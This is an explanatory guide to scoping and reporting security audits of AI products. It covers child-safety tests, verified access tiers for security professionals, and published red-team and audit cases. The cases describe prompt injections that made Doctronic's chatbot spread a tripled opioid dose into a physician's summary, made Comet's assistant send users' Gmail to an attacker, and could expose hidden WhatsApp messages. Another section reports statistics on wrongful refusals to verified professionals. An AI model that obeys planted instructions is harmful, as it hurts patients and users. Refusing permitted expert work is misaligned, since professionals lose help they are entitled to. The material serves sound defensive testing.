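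To measure how well a product protects a child, a tester could run the same long conversations on two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old with parental controls on and one registered to an adult. If the child's account gets as many harmful answers as the adult's, the age setting isn't protecting the child. The tester should also try to change the child's registered age and, in separate conversations, to talk the model out of its restrictions, and should report the three results separately because a single "child safety score" would hide which failure had occurred.

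The Department for Education expects suppliers to involve children in testing. Children can show how they use a product and whether they understand its warnings. Adults should play the child in conversations about self-harm, since a test that produces a harmful answer would otherwise expose a real child to it.

### When strict safeguards keep children from help

A model that refused every message about self-harm would turn away a 14-year-old who wants to know how to help a friend. A child who tells a chatbot something they have told nobody else, and gets "I can't answer that", may not then tell a person.

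The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI dropped its refusal rule to keep users engaged. Whatever the motive, one can reasonably argue for letting a model respond with sympathy and point the user to help. An instruction never to leave the conversation is much harder to defend, because sometimes the best thing a chatbot can do for a child is to stop and send them to an adult.

A safeguard can block dangerous information without rejecting the child. According to the complaint, a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. The Department for Education expects school products to detect distress, use supportive language, always direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead. A tester can check for each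 of these behaviours, and should count a bare refusal to a child in distress as a failure.

Some pupils will stop asking sensitive questions once they know that an alert may go to a teacher. That is a reason to limit what staff see, and the department already expects reports on pupils' emotional engagement to leave out what they wrote. Keeping the alerts secret would be worse. The department cites the Information Commissioner's code, under which services should tell children clearly when monitoring them.

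Age checks affect adults too. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and estimates ages from how people use it. If it recognises 90% of the minors, 10,000 still get the adult version. If it also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 45,000 adults have to prove their age or accept a children's product. Proof could mean an identity document or a face scan, which the service or its contractor then has to keep safe. A stricter threshold would catch more minors, but more adults would have to prove their age.

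The age check matters more when the adult version is more permissive. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults as it extended its age checks. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people with no mental health problems. A child who passed as an adult would also get the less restricted version.

Schools can avoid most of this trade-off. They already know their pupils' ages and can issue the accounts themselves, so nobody has to upload a passport to prove their age. The operator of a public chatbot has no such records and has to assume that some of the users it treats as adults are children. The protections against the worst harms should therefore work on adult accounts too.

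## Products for professionals: who is allowed the answer

A school can use what it knows about its pupils to restrict what they see, whereas a company that serves professionals needs to know who its users are so that it can give them answers it withholds from the public. A toxicologist needs to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a defence lawyer may need a clear account of how a fraud worked. A professional product should answer these questions, even though a general chatbot that answered them for anyone who asked might have a safeguard failure.

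OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for code that exploits CVE-2025-55182, a flaw that can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. GPT-5.5 may refuse an ordinary user and instead offer a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user OpenAI had verified as a defender, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

In a professional product, an auditor therefore has less reason to report expert answers as failures, and should report unnecessary refusals instead. How the product decides who its users are matters much more, because that decision limits who can get expert answers, as refusals do in a public product.

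### Why a typed claim shouldn't unlock anything

The cheapest way to identify doctors is to believe anyone who types "I am a doctor". This stops working once people learn about it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is a doctor, given that they claim to be one, are

(odds before the claim) × P(claim | doctor) / P(claim | not a doctor).

If claiming to be a doctor unlocks restricted answers, nearly everyone who wants those answers will make the claim, whether or not they are doctors. The claim therefore provides almost no information. If one in 20 of the people who want an answer is a doctor, only about the same fraction of those who claim to be doctors will be telling the truth.

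A model can still choose its vocabulary or skip basic explanations based on a user's claim to be a professional, as long as it gives only information that any user could have. People can gain a lot by falsely claiming a medical degree but rarely gain anything by falsely admitting to a planned crime, so the model can also act on a statement that counts against the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide to its scheme for security professionals, prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access.

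The check therefore has to happen outside the conversation, when a person applies for access and each time they log in. Ordinary software can then apply the safeguards that go with the account, whatever the user types. A user's verified profession only partly determines what the assistant should tell them. A hospital's assistant may discuss fatal doses with any of its doctors, but it should open a patient's record only for those treating that patient. A law firm's assistant should keep a client's papers from lawyers the firm has barred from the case.

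### Verified access in late 2026

The current Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards for different users, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers Mythos only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted.

Anthropic introduced its current tiers for security work on 6 October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they combine an earlier verification scheme with Project Glasswing, which gave access to Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals, and later added tiers with more permissive models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two further tiers, Blue and Red, from August.

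| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, secure login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
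| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test critical systems, review with the US government | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other acts that Anthropic bans in every tier |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity verification, legal attestations, secure accounts | Defensive work without the safeguards around the model | Requests that GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses |
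| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | As for Blue, with approval for advanced work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less | Work outside the approved use |

How much proof of profession an applicant needs depends on the tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows Anthropic a photo identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. A passport doesn't show what someone does for a living, so Anthropic relies partly on the applicant's own description. That seems acceptable because Defense Access is the tier that unlocks the least.

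To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs stronger evidence, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Approval in one field doesn't extend to others. A security team approved for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access is still subject to the company's ordinary biology safeguards, and life scientists apply through a separate programme.

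Approval also doesn't extend to an organisation's customers. By default, Anthropic allows members to use their access only for their own security work. A firm can apply to run a service in which its staff use Claude and customers receive only results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, such as chatbots.

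### How often safeguards stop professionals

AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, reports that Claude Code refused to help its writer analyse a worm that was targeting Claude Code, and referred the writer to the verification programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models.

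An average over all users hides this problem, as it did in Anthropic's classifier study. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the new safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions. But Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have lost Fable 5's help with much of their ordinary work. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

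OpenAI has measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing authentication or combining several exploits, in different tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests in its public version and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which suggests that most refusals came from the model's own training rather than the safeguards around it. In Daybreak Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

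Anthropic ran a similar comparison on Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The developers intended these blocks for anonymous members of the public, but each one is a wrong refusal when the user is an authorised penetration tester with only public access. The wrong-refusal rate for such a tester is 100% in Anthropic's test, and 98.5% in OpenAI's if we count every uncompleted request as a refusal. Each company chose its own tasks and tested its own models. The tasks were also unusually advanced, so routine defensive work should get through more often.

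Under Red Team Access, the model completed 68% of the trials. Anthropic separately reports a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 on this benchmark without safeguards. The 16 failures were therefore probably due to limits in the model's ability, and the remaining safeguards seem to hinder an approved tester very little on these tasks.

Outside security, the loss in performance can be small even for people without verified access. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. None of these figures measures how often a product wrongly refuses a clinician or a lawyer. A company that sells to them has to measure that on questions from their work.

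### What an auditor tests when identity is the control

Someone who steals a verified account can ask for anything its owner could, without a jailbreak. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since 1 September, so a stolen password alone is no longer enough. Programs usually connect with an API key instead, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic has required Defense Access members to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. From 15 December 2026, this tier no longer allows long-lived keys.

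An auditor can try an expired key, search shared code for keys, and check that former staff can no longer log in.

If five testers share one login, nobody can tell which of them made a dangerous request. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, so a customer's accountant gets it along with the security staff. On its Enterprise plans and developer platform, an administrator can limit access to certain people. The auditor should log in as someone outside that group and check that the restricted help is unavailable.

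Organisations can make false claims, as individuals can. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices. A member can hire an auditor to check whether its attestations are true. The company that runs the scheme is responsible for finding out whether someone could get in with an invented profession, and nobody should test this without its permission.

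Jailbreaks still belong in such an audit when they give a user help reserved for another tier. If a user with Defense Access jailbreaks the model and gets the help with attacks that Anthropic reserves for Red Team members, that user has broken a written rule about who may receive this help, just as a member of the public would by jailbreaking Fable 5.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares verified access with banks' checks on their customers. American law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with money, and "willful blindness" was no defence. The comparison is helpful because a bank also has to learn about a customer's business, which an identity document doesn't show.

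Monitoring customers after admission can put their confidential information at risk. Anthropic's 30-day data retention applies to Mythos models too, though some organisations are exempt. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't repaired, and a lawyer's may contain privileged material. An auditor should therefore also check where these records go and who can read them.

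### A false dose in a doctor's note

Verifying users doesn't protect a professional from false information that someone else put into the system. Doctronic, an AI health service, offers a public chatbot and runs a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, says the pilot covers renewals of about 190 common medicines without human intervention. The state relaxed some rules for the pilot, but the agreement from the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) leaves all cybersecurity law in force.

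In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published in March, reports that the chatbot accepted false claims of authority, including announcements from health bodies that don't exist. It then repeated a conspiracy theory about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. It also gave instructions for making the drug, though Mindgard couldn't judge whether they were accurate.

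In the most serious result, a false drug dose spread from the chat into a summary for a physician. Mindgard got the chatbot to accept a standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, that was three times the real one. When the testers, posing as a patient, asked for a consultation, Doctronic wrote a summary that presented the tripled dose as its own recommendation, with no sign that the patient had supplied it. Doctronic also stored the summary and added it to the chatbot's instructions in later conversations, so the false dose could persist after the user deleted the original chat.

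Mindgard didn't show that a false dose reached a real prescription. It didn't request or fill any prescriptions, and it didn't interfere with a real patient's consultation. There is also no evidence that a physician acted on the summary. Mindgard points out that American doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

Doctronic and Utah's AI office replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the hardened system that runs the pilot, according to The Next Web (2026). BestHub's *AI Doctor Can Be Hijacked to Alter Prescription Dosage*, a secondhand account, adds that Doctronic said the AI has no authority to prescribe and the pilot has extra layers of protection. The state also excludes controlled substances, such as OxyContin, from the pilot. Doctronic said it took the findings seriously and was improving its defences.

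Mindgard sent its findings on 23 January, and Doctronic's support system automatically closed the request two days later. The researchers told Axios in March that the flaws persisted (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026). Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but the reported replies contain no denial that the chatbot produced these outputs.

Doctronic's reply is a good answer to the claim that the test produced a dangerous prescription, but it doesn't address the finding about the summary, which affects a physician who took no part in the chat. The fault is that a patient's unverified statement reached the physician as a clinical recommendation. Checking identities wouldn't have prevented this, because the patient may be who they claim to be and the physician is a doctor.

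An auditor should report this as a fault in the integrity of the record, whether or not a physician would have noticed the dose. Doctronic could mark which parts of a summary are based on the patient's statements and have ordinary software compare each dose with a trusted reference. For renewals, the software could also refuse any dose above the existing prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require the pilot to have access to the patient's existing health record, which would give it an independent source for comparison. To learn whether the pilot resists the same attack, an auditor has to test the pilot's own system.

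### Looser access for experts or fewer accounts to steal

Many security professionals want developers to loosen safeguards for people who do defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised the open letter against the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

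Project Glasswing's results support his side. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them were critical or high in severity. CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they don't show how many of the flaws a public model would also have found.

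Verified access also gives AI companies power over who can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A skilled freelance tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access because only organisations can apply.

The case for caution is that one stolen account can give a criminal everything the public safeguards withhold. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks of misuse and misalignment. Suppose each account has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. An organisation with 25 users then has about a 22% chance of losing at least one account, and one with 75 users has about a 53% chance. Limiting the number of users reduces the risk, but a scheme with hundreds of member organisations should expect some thefts.

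There is little public evidence of such misuse so far. Anthropic (2026) reviewed notable cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish, Mythos had few users at the time, and the wider tiers opened later.

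The two sides could agree more often if they considered how much a thief could do with each type of account. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company is building Mythos 5 into existing security products. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, such a product gives users only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a suggested patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. A thief would gain much less from an account for one of these products than from direct access to the model, although a list of unrepaired flaws in the victim's code would still be valuable.

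A restricted product of this kind is probably enough for most companies that want to find and fix flaws in their own software. But it doesn't help a penetration tester who has to write a working exploit to show a client that a flaw is real. These testers need the less restricted model, so they should face the strictest checks on identity and account security.

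## How to write the scope of an audit

A client and an auditor can settle most disputes about jailbreaks before testing starts if they agree on the harmful results that the testers should try to cause. Five questions about the product produce the list:

1. Does the model hold authority that its user lacks? If so, test jailbreaks that would let the user read, change or spend something without permission.
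2. Can one user's input affect another person? If so, test jailbreaks that would change what that person sees or what the product does for them.
3. Does the release depend on blocking a dangerous capability? If so, test jailbreaks that would unlock it.
4. Is the user someone the product must protect? If so, test jailbreaks that would get that user the content or functions the product should withhold.
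5. Does a law or contract promise resistance to jailbreaks? If so, test what it promises.

If the client answers "yes" to any question, the audit covers jailbreaks, but only those that produce the behaviour named in that question. For the shop whose assistant can issue refunds, the testers would try to get refunds above the limit, but would not check whether the assistant can be made to swear. The client should answer all five questions, because each "yes" can add a different behaviour. If every answer is "no", the audit can leave jailbreaks out.

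The questions about authority and other people come first because a client can usually answer them from a diagram of the product. *LLMs in Applications* (2025), by the application-testing firm Include Security, starts with nearly the same questions. It treats "what can the model access?" as the most important one and uses the answer to set the length of a test. In its example, a support chatbot can reset a customer's security token, and only the system prompt tells it to refuse requests for other people's tokens. A customer rewords a refused request and receives someone else's new token. Include Security prefers that the chatbot explain how customers can reset their own tokens. If the chatbot has to reset them itself, ordinary software should check each request, as with the refunds.

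The question about dangerous capabilities is mainly for the model's developer. A deployer should answer "yes" if it has verified access to a version with fewer safeguards. Otherwise it only has to confirm that the developer's safeguards are running in its product.

Answering the last question requires reading the contracts and the relevant law. The English school standards explicitly call for protection against jailbreaking, but most rules are vaguer. According to Standard Intelligence's *AI-specific threats*, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address attacks specific to AI, which leaves the client and auditor to decide which attacks matter for the product.

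### Three products on the same model

Suppose three companies build products on one model, with the developer's ordinary public safeguards.

A retailer's support assistant uses public help pages to answer customers' questions. It has no tools, only the retailer's staff can edit the pages, and only the customer sees the assistant's replies. The retailer has promised nothing about jailbreaks. The answer to all five questions is therefore "no".

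A homework helper serves pupils aged 11 to 14 in English schools. The answers to the questions about protected users and promises are both "yes", so testers should try to make it produce content that it is supposed to keep from children.

Suppose hospital staff use an AI assistant to look up drug doses. Pharmacists can add local notes to a drug's entry, and the assistant reads those notes when a colleague asks about the drug. One user's input can therefore change the dose that another user sees, which could harm a patient. The testers should try to change a displayed dose by planting a note, using a jailbreak if the note alone doesn't work.

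| | Retailer's assistant | Homework helper | Drug-dose reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The model can reach only the public pages | Pupils can't change settings or lift time limits | Only pharmacists can add notes |
| Indirect injection | Only a check on who can edit the pages | Planted text in worksheets and other shared material | Planted text in local notes and imported documents |
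| Handling of output | Browsers treat answers as plain text | The same, including on teachers' screens | The same, and each dose matches the approved source |
| Prohibited content | Not tested | Tested with jailbreaks and in long, ordinary conversations | Staff should get expert answers, so testers count wrong refusals |
| Age or identity checks | None needed | A pupil can't open an adult's account | Former staff can't log in |
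| Excluded | All jailbreaks | Expert misuse, such as biological weapons, which the developer tests | Jailbreaks that affect only the answer of the person typing |
| Who must fix a failure | The retailer | The supplier, with the developer if the model's refusals are at fault | The hospital for accounts, and the product's maker for the rest |

Testers should report it if a homework helper tells a 12-year-old how much of a painkiller is fatal, or if a drug reference refuses to tell a doctor the same thing.

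The answers to the five questions can change after the audit. If the retailer lets its assistant look up orders, and the assistant can open any customer's order, the answer to the authority question becomes "yes". So the scope should list the changes that require a new test, such as a new tool, a new source of documents or a new group of users.

### Naming results in the contract

The word "jailbreak" gives testers little guidance about priorities. In *Pentesting for AI and Large Language Models*, which describes how HackerOne runs the penetration tests it sells, Manjesh S. considers jailbreaks more severe than other prompt injections because they make a model abandon its security protocols entirely. But HackerDNA tells testers to leave jailbreaks until last, so two firms could accept the same contract and spend their time very differently.

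It's safer for the scope to name the result the testers will try to produce. For the drug reference, the contract might read: "The testers will try to make a local note change the dose that a colleague sees. They may use any prompt, including a jailbreak. They will not report expert answers to authorised staff as failures."

A client can only authorise tests of what it controls. Before the work starts, it should check that the model developer's terms allow jailbreak attempts through its account. Otherwise, the developer may suspend the account, which could take the client's product offline.

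### What the standards say

Clients often want to cite a published standard in place of their own wording. Three documents are relevant, and they treat jailbreaks differently.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. NIST sorts attackers' goals into availability, integrity and privacy, the usual security concerns, and adds "misuse enablement" for attackers who want output that the system's owner has restricted.

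NIST AI 100-2 offers a helpful compromise because it treats a jailbreak as a deliberate attack without claiming that a harmful answer damages anyone's data. It also notes that the same techniques can serve several goals, so a prompt that obtains prohibited content from one product may obtain private information from another. But the taxonomy only classifies attacks, so a client who cites it still has to choose which ones the audit will test.

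OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is meant for audits. OWASP lists version 1.0 as the latest stable version, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has one of three levels, and Level 1 applies to every AI application, including internal tools. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, which a Japanese translation site reproduces from what seems to be a draft from before version 1.0, has two Level 1 requirements on jailbreaks. One is to have safeguards that stop the model from generating prohibited content, and the other is to run a set of tests, including jailbreak attempts, at every model update. Attacks designed to defeat a product's particular defences appear only at Level 3.

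If the final wording is similar, the standard requires more than the five questions do, because it would also apply to the retailer's assistant. But the auditor only has to verify that a test set exists and that someone runs it, which may take an hour with the right records. Searching for new jailbreaks could take weeks. A client who writes "Level 1" into a contract should quote the requirements from version 1.0 and specify which of these two jobs the auditor should do.

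The standard's *Preface* limits it to controls that reduce a security, privacy or safety risk, and excludes those that serve only business objectives. The standard would presumably cover a rule that protects children from harmful content, but not one that protects only the retailer's image.

Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* reports that the third document, the OWASP AI Testing Guide, reached version 1.0 in November 2025. The guide covers tests of the application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP gives direct and indirect prompt injection separate tests and identifies threats to responsible AI in a separate chapter. Since OWASP elsewhere calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, it fits most naturally under the direct test. However, the guide's aim is wider than security. HackerNoobTips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* describes the aim as trustworthiness, which also includes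 problems such as declining model performance over time. A failed test is therefore not necessarily a security finding.

### A published audit of WhatsApp's summaries

Few companies publish their audits, but Meta has published an audit of a service that summarises WhatsApp messages. When a user asks for a summary, the service sends a batch of messages to a language model that Meta runs. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit, which the security firm NCC Group carried out in the first half of 2025. The audit took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. By the end, Meta had fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one low-risk finding for later.

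The audit covered the service's design and encryption, the protected hardware it runs on, the choice of language models, and the models' system prompts. The auditors mostly read source code and did some testing on development versions. They left out outside services such as Cloudflare and Fastly, and the other software that Meta's code depends on.

Meta also gave the auditors seven assurances to check, including that the service keeps no access to messages after returning a summary, and that an attacker can't single out one user's data without trying to compromise the whole service. This is a good way to begin an audit because the client has written down its security policy and the auditors know what would count as a breach.

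None of the seven assurances concerns what a summary may contain. Meta uses a second model to check whether summaries comply with its standards, and the auditors judged that model and its instructions fit for purpose, but their scope lists no attempt to get prohibited content past it. This omission seems reasonable because a user who jailbreaks the summariser affects only their own summary, and a group member who wants to show other people something abusive can post it themselves.

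The auditors concluded that prompt injection wasn't a serious risk to the service, because the model has no access to sensitive functions and the worst result would be an incorrect summary. But they also filed a finding called "Conversation Exfiltration Via Cross-User Prompt Injection". Someone who joins a group late may not be able to see its earlier messages, but the model may read them when another member asks for a summary. The newcomer could post text that makes the summary reveal those messages, although other members would probably notice it. An auditor who asked only what tools the model had could easily have missed this, so the question about other people has to be separate from the one about authority.

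Trail of Bits reviewed the wider system in the same year. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues and rates eight of them high, whereas NCC Group rated none of its findings above medium. The difference suggests that a client shouldn't treat one firm's list as complete. It doesn't show that one firm did better work, because the two may have used different scopes and rating scales.

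Trail of Bits had a narrower aim when the AI company Perplexity hired it to test the Comet browser before launch. Comet's assistant can read web pages and act in accounts where the user has logged in. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the firm first mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The firm then built several attacks that made the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page. The article describes no tests for prohibited content. Email theft was a sensible focus for a product with so much access to private accounts.

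### What the report must state

As in a safeguard evaluation, a success rate depends heavily on both the testers' method and the model. Promptfoo, a vendor of testing tools, raised its attack success rate on one model from 4.3% to 61.0% with single-message jailbreaks, and to 78.5% with jailbreaks spread over a conversation. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of eight open-weight models, attacks over several messages succeeded about 26% of the time against the most resistant model and about 93% of the time against the least resistant.

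The report should therefore give at least the following:

- **Model version and settings**, including which classifiers were running and the date of the test.
- **System prompt**, in full or by a revision number that the client can look up.
- **Method**, including the kinds of attack, the languages, the type of account and whether the testers used automated tools.
- **Number of attempts** for each kind of attack, with the number that succeeded.
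- **Grading**, meaning what counted as a success and whether a person or a model decided.

Neeraj Gupta of the security company SpecterOps gives a similar list in Techzine's *SpecterOps*. He also recommends testing against a baseline, so that the client can see whether a repair improved anything. He warns that manual testers sometimes rerun an attack on the wrong configuration. If the attack later succeeds, a client who can't reconstruct the original configuration won't know whether the repair failed or something else changed.

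The testers should agree on how to grade answers before they see any. For the homework helper, for instance, they have to decide whether a vague reply counts as prohibited content. If a model does the grading, a person should check a sample of its grades.

Security findings and content issues belong in separate lists, and the five questions determine which list a result goes in. If a pupil gets sexual content from the homework helper, that is a security finding, because the scope names it as something the product must prevent. If a tester happens to make the retailer's assistant swear, that is a content issue, and the retailer can pass it to whoever manages the product.

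Listing prohibited content and data leaks together can give the wrong impression of where a product is weak. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 AI products in 2024. Jailbreaks spread over several messages obtained prohibited content but were generally ineffective at leaking data. The models have changed since then, but a single success rate for such products would still hide that they protected data better.

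### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get prohibited content from the homework helper, and none succeeds. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%.

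A bound of 1% is weaker than it sounds, because a jailbreak that succeeds about 1% of the time would probably work within 300 attempts, as in the refund example. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, the testers would need to make about 8,500 attempts without a success. This is feasible with automated tools but not by hand.

The bound also applies only to the attacks the testers tried, in the proportions they tried them. If they made 30 attempts with each of ten techniques, the bound for any one technique is nearly 10%. An attacker who knows which technique works best will use only that one. If the testers instead repeated one prompt 300 times, they learned a lot about that prompt and almost nothing about other prompts.

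The Comet audit shows that small differences in an attack's text can change whether it works. One attack contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when Trail of Bits corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. If the testers had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have recorded the attack as a failure and stopped testing it.

NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck" could find, and that they describe a model only at the time of testing. The WhatsApp auditors noted that the code they reviewed might differ from the code at launch. Auditors should therefore report a result such as "no success in 300 attempts with these ten techniques on this version" and avoid calling the product resistant to jailbreaks.

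### Whether a wide scope wastes the budget

Some security teams reasonably object that if jailbreaks are in scope, testers will spend the client's money on them because they are so easy to find. Promptfoo made its first critical finding five minutes into a test that it described as focused on jailbreaks and harmful content rather than a full security review. A tester who needs something to show for the first day will be tempted to keep collecting jailbreaks while a flaw in the access controls goes unnoticed.

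Limiting the scope to named results removes most of the temptation, because a swearing chatbot no longer counts as a finding. The client can also fix the hours in advance. Include Security recommends fewer hours for a model with little access and more for one that can reach private data or important functions. When time is short, Manjesh S. advises clients to concentrate on the most critical parts, such as those that deal directly with customers.

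The share of the budget that should go to jailbreaks also depends on where the protection is. For the refund assistant, one successful jailbreak is enough to show that the limit is missing. The homework helper relies on the model's own behaviour for much of its protection, so it makes sense to spend much more on testing jailbreaks and long conversations.

However, a fault that is easy to find can be serious. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts mostly asked Meta's assistant to change an email address. If a tester can find a fault in five minutes, many attackers can too. When the fault lets them do something on the client's list, the client should want to know on the first day.
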